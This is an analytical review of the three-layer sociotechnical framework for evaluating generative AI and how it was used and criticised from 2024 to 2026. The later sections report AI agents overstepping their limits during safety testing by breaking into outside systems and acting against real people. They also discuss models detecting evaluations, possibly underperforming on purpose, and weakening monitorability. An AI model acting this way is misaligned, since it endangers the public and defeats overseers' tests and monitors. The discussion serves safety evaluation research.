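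The paper's reliance on the deepfake literature is also a weakness, because the authors argue that generative models differ from deepfakes. They measured nothing, so the paper doesn't estimate how common each harm is or how well any safeguard works. The missing test of likeness generation would be fairly simple for celebrities. An evaluator could prompt a model with names alone and ask people whether they recognise the results. For private people, the evaluator would need their consent and the help of someone who knows them. The Grok case suggests adding a test in which the evaluator supplies a photograph and asks for a harmful edit.

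### Bariach's essays on world models and agents

In 2026 Bariach published two essays in the magazine *Noema* about AI systems that act. The January essay, *When AI & Human Worlds Collide*, concerns world models, in which robots and other agents can practise. He warns that a simulation can look convincing and still get the physics wrong, and that AI systems tend to lose rare events first, such as a child running into traffic. A robot's mistake may injure someone rather than mislead them, as a chatbot's might. He treats the choice of training data as a sociotechnical decision because it helps determine what an agent can teach itself. He argues that existing risk frameworks do not adequately cover these systems, but thinks too much caution would also be a moral failure, given the possible benefits in surgery and transport.

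*Why AI Doesn't Need A 'Mind' To Matter* (Bariach, 2026) discusses Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents were supposed to post. Many observers wondered whether the agents were conscious, while security researchers worried that they could leak personal data or that attackers could impersonate them. Bariach sides with the researchers, arguing that an agent that reliably pursues goals and acquires resources can do damage whether or not it has an inner life. He draws on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who compared looking for a mind behind behaviour to watching a cricket match and looking for "team spirit" as something separate from the play.

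Bariach accepts that talk of agents can hide the human decisions behind them, and that different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The second point matters more for safety evaluation than he acknowledges. Two agents that behave identically in every test may act differently in an untested situation, and an evaluator who studies only their behaviour would have no warning.

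## How the framework was used and tested from 2024 to 2026

A month after the October 2023 paper appeared, Stanford University hosted a two-day workshop on sociotechnical AI safety. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who helped to organise it, wrote in *Sociotechnical AI Safety workshop at Stanford* that AI safety should not be "restricted to a narrowly technical approach", a view also found in the paper. Two of the paper's authors, Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel, spoke there, but they presented a different project, in which focus groups from marginalised communities discussed how a language model should behave. Valenzuela and Harding's account of the event, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), mentions neither the paper nor its layers.

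A shared background in safety engineering explains the resemblance at least as well as influence does. Shalaleh Rismani, for instance, presented System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from Leveson's school in which analysts name the losses they want to prevent, then look for interactions that could cause them. Weidinger and colleagues had already cited her work as similar to their own. Her audience doubted that the method would suit chatbots because their inputs and outputs are so open-ended, and the DeepMind group has much the same difficulty choosing which contexts to test.

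A citation is better evidence of influence, although it may still be weak. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a paper on hazard analysis for AI, lists the 2023 paper in its references. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among people who label data, describes all three of the framework's layers.

In a commentary, CREST, a British centre that studies security threats, extends the layers, which it credits to Weidinger and colleagues, to malicious code, radicalisation and attack planning. An evaluator might start by testing whether a model can write malware, but the danger also depends on who wants malware, how ready they are to adopt new tools and how their groups work.

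CREST's cases change the human interaction layer considerably because the danger comes from the user. Most of the user studies in the 2023 paper look for harm to participants or mistakes they make, and researchers can't recruit terrorists for such studies. CREST proposes adding intelligence-led assessments of how malicious actors operate, though much of the evidence would then probably not be public.

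CREST also repeats the 2023 survey's figures, but it lists 5.3% of evaluations as covering human interaction and 9.1% as covering systemic impact, the reverse of Weidinger and Isaac's summary. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, which Weidinger and Isaac co-wrote, has the same order as CREST, with under 6% for human interaction and under 10% for broader context, so it is unclear which of the two outer layers had fewer evaluations in 2023.

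### An alternative that divides the system from society

At Stanford, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, presented a different way to organise evaluation. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues first published it in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* in June 2023, four months before the DeepMind paper, so it can't derive from that paper. The DeepMind group cites the Solaiman paper, and a later version of the Solaiman paper cites the DeepMind framework.

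Thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government helped develop the scheme. They discussed what impacts generative AI might have, then examined whether anyone could measure them. The first part of the scheme covers the base system, meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen a use for it. Evaluators examine it for bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, privacy, financial cost, environmental impact and the labour used to prepare data and moderate content. The second part covers people and society under five headings, including "trustworthiness and autonomy" and "concentration of authority".

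Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind give human interaction its own layer, whereas Solaiman and colleagues treat effects on individuals and on whole societies together. Weidinger's group places harm to people who label toxic material in the human interaction layer. Solaiman's group assigns it to the base system, which makes sense because the harm occurs while a company is building the model, regardless of who later uses it. Solaiman's scheme is better for keeping such harms from production in view, but the three layers are more useful for planning research, since an experiment on trust and a study of employment need different methods and different people.

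Solaiman and colleagues also qualify the idea that a capability can't be judged safe or dangerous without knowing its context. They point out that testing a system on its own can reveal patterns that are unacceptable in any context. Sexual images of children are one example, and a developer doesn't need a user study before blocking them.

### The evaluation of AI assistants

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) applied the three layers, under slightly different names, to assistants that plan and carry out tasks for a user. Bariach is not among its 57 authors, but eight of the ten people who wrote its evaluation chapter had co-written the 2023 paper, which appears in the bibliography. The chapter continues the same group's work, so it does not show that outsiders had adopted the framework.

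Assistants make the human interaction layer harder to study because people may use them for months or years. Researchers can ask users how happy they feel after a conversation, but Gabriel and colleagues wanted them to keep asking over time, since trust and attachment may take a while to appear. Collecting more data on well-being can also intrude on users' privacy. Gabriel and colleagues considered existing evaluations of manipulation and inappropriate relationships limited or missing.

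An evaluator can check for some warning signs without involving users, such as whether an assistant claims to have preferences or a family history, which may lead people to treat it as a person. Gabriel and colleagues are more sceptical of giving AI systems psychological tests designed for humans. A test of empathy relies on assumptions about bodies, memory and learning that may not hold for a model, and the model may have learned the correct answers from its training data.

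Their most practical suggestion is to widen the job of companies' user-testing teams. These teams already have the skills and equipment to run studies with people, so this would cost less than building a new department. But they also work for the product and would need some protection if they found a reason to delay it.

Assistants can also affect one another. If each seeks the best result for its own user, all the users may end up worse off, and a study of one assistant with one user would miss this. Gabriel and colleagues call for research on such effects. None of the framework's three layers is specific to them, but systemic impact is the closest fit.

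### Whether the context gap has narrowed

*Toward an evaluation science* (2025) cites the 2023 paper and reuses its misinformation example, but repeats the old figures without a new count. Its main addition is a way for the layers to improve one another. For example, if monitoring shows that a model writes working computer code which users often misunderstand and misapply, developers can add a test of whether the code is easy to read and catch the problem earlier in the next model.

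The paper also reports that running HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, once on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones, even without study participants.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) addressed a narrower question in the largest later survey, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. They collected 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 post-release sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored the reporting for each of Solaiman and colleagues' seven base-system categories from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result in context). They also held ten interviews with representatives of companies and non-profits that develop models.

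Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Outsiders probably report in more detail, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The team found the outside papers by searching for evaluations in each category, so outsiders who had evaluated nothing were not in the sample, while developers scored 0 for every category they left out. The scores also measure how fully someone reported an evaluation, not the quality of the evaluation.

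The average score for environmental costs in developers' own reports fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022, when the sample contained only four models, to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Reporting on bias also declined, but it recovered in the last quarter covered. One interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies preferred to report nothing, and another said that their company downplayed bias because of the political climate. Only about 8% of developers' reports covered data and moderation labour, and outsiders could do little to fill that gap without information from the companies.

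None of this shows whether the context gap narrowed, because Reuel and colleagues left effects on people and society out of their study. They rejected the 2023 taxonomy as "too narrowly scoped to only model behaviors". That criticism is odd, because the taxonomy also includes unfair pay for data workers and damage to the economy. They instead chose a scheme from work led by Solaiman and Talat, who were advisers on the study.

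*Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) still describes many evaluations as purely or mainly technical, but gives no count. Some newer tests take more account of users. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, announced RealityTest, a benchmark of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. It is based on how real users ask the question and covers five languages in text and speech. But it tests the system's answer, not what the user believes afterwards, so it belongs mostly to the capability layer. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 count, and without a new count there is no good evidence that the gap has narrowed.

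### Evidence from classrooms and call centres

Two randomised trials from 2026 are examples of the evidence the framework calls for, although nothing suggests that it inspired them. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026) reports that maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread, after eight weeks of teacher-led work with Google's Gemini tutor. This was more than a typical year's progress, and the stronger students gained most. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026), Liu and colleagues found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades at a US university by 0.37 standard deviations. Their trial covered 30 instructors and compared sections of the same course.

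Random assignment makes it likely that the tutors caused these differences. A benchmark that checked the accuracy of a tutor's explanations would have predicted neither the size of the gain nor the loss. But the students, the tutors and the measures of success all differed between the two trials, so comparing them can't show which of these explains the different results. The teachers' supervision in Sierra Leone is one plausible explanation. Google was also evaluating its own product there, a conflict of interest that the DeepMind framework does not remove.

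Both trials are mainly evidence about human interaction. The larger gains for stronger students hint at a systemic effect, since a tutor that helps them most could widen inequality if many schools adopted it, but eight weeks is too short to show whether it would.

Researchers studying systemic impact can rarely run randomised experiments. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. Call centres are a promising place to look for an effect because many companies use chatbots to answer customers' questions. But researchers cannot observe what employment would have been without chatbots, and employers may also have cut jobs because demand was weaker,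 or moved them abroad. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that contact centre and business process firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the country's industry association.

Researchers could learn more by comparing companies that adopted chatbots at different times, as the Stack Overflow study compared places with different access. But early adopters may differ from other companies in other ways. For example, a company already planning to cut staff might be the first to buy a chatbot.

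### Objections to the framework

The 2023 paper seems to have received no detailed published critique, only passing remarks such as those by Reuel and colleagues. Its argument is nevertheless open to some fairly obvious objections.

Studies of users and society often come after a system's release, when the harm may already have happened. *Toward an evaluation science* addresses this problem through a comparison with medicine, where researchers test a drug in stages before approval and doctors report side effects afterwards. An American database of such reports helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. The authorities then issued a warning and changed the recommended dosage for boys aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

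But regulators can keep a drug off the market until its trials are finished. AI testers can't delay a release, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some of them now get far less time with a model beforehand. A developer could still run something like the eight-week Sierra Leone trial with a small group before releasing a system widely, though the main obstacle is that release schedules don't allow time for it.

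The call centre figures support a second complaint, that nobody can trace a systemic effect to a particular AI system. Some of this difficulty is permanent, but some comes from secrecy. To estimate a model's emissions, an outsider needs to know how much computing it used and where the data centre is, and one of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees said that some computing providers won't even give the zip code. Disclosure rules could solve that. Some decisions also don't depend on knowing which company caused an effect. A government planning to retrain call centre workers mainly needs to know how the AI industry as a whole is affecting their jobs.

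Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation critical but insufficient, so they accept that developers must find out what a model can do before anyone is exposed to it. Someone worried about biological weapons could reasonably object on this point only if studies of users take money and time away from tests for the gravest dangers.

Events in 2026 also showed that capability tests can put outsiders at risk. Axios reported that in July, OpenAI's models autonomously broke into Hugging Face's systems during safety testing. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the institute's own tests of hacking ability, in which testers gave AI agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had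 tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of the tests, which allowed it to resume most of its evaluation work.

Internet access made the test more realistic but put the public at risk. Without it, the test would have revealed less about what an attacker could do with the agents. The test's safety depended on both the model and the institute's procedures, as a sociotechnical approach would lead one to expect.

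The framework sets no threshold for release, and of the objections to it, this one has the weakest reply. Gabriel and colleagues propose no threshold for assistants either. At Stanford, the audience asked Solaiman how evaluations could have real consequences when the companies running them also want profitable models. She answered that it depends on the topic, and that a result suggesting a model could promote terrorism is more likely to have an impact. One person interviewed by Reuel and colleagues said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

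Researchers can reasonably leave it to society to decide how much risk is acceptable, but where no public body has decided, the developer does. A company could evaluate a model at all three layers, get bad results and release it anyway without breaking any specific rule in the framework.

### Models that suspect they are being tested

A newer problem for the capability tests is that models may suspect they are being tested. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for instance when it has a chance to break a rule.

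The model may have considered that it was being tested without being sure of it or behaving differently as a result. But suppose a model always declines to misuse a password it finds in tests. If it nearly always suspects a test, it might decline anywhere, or only when it thinks someone may be watching, and more tests of the same kind would not show which. This is a practical example of the difficulty with Bariach's focus on how agents behave.

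Tests of skill are less distorted when a model detects signs that it is being tested. A model that breaks into a practice computer has shown that it can do so, but a failure is harder to interpret because the model may have deliberately underperformed.

One response is to make tests look more like ordinary use. *Toward an evaluation science* recommends building pre-release benchmarks from records of real conversations, mainly so that they reflect what users do, which might also make them harder for a model to recognise as tests. Another response is to rely more on monitoring after release. Developers now commonly have one model read another's actions and written reasoning, which works only while these reveal what the agent is doing. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's findings, that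 many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

Studies of people avoid part of this problem. A trial that measures students' maths scores depends much less on whether the AI tutor detects that it is being evaluated, because the students really are using it and their scores are the result that matters. But such a trial would probably be too small to catch the rare, dangerous actions that alignment evaluations most need to find.
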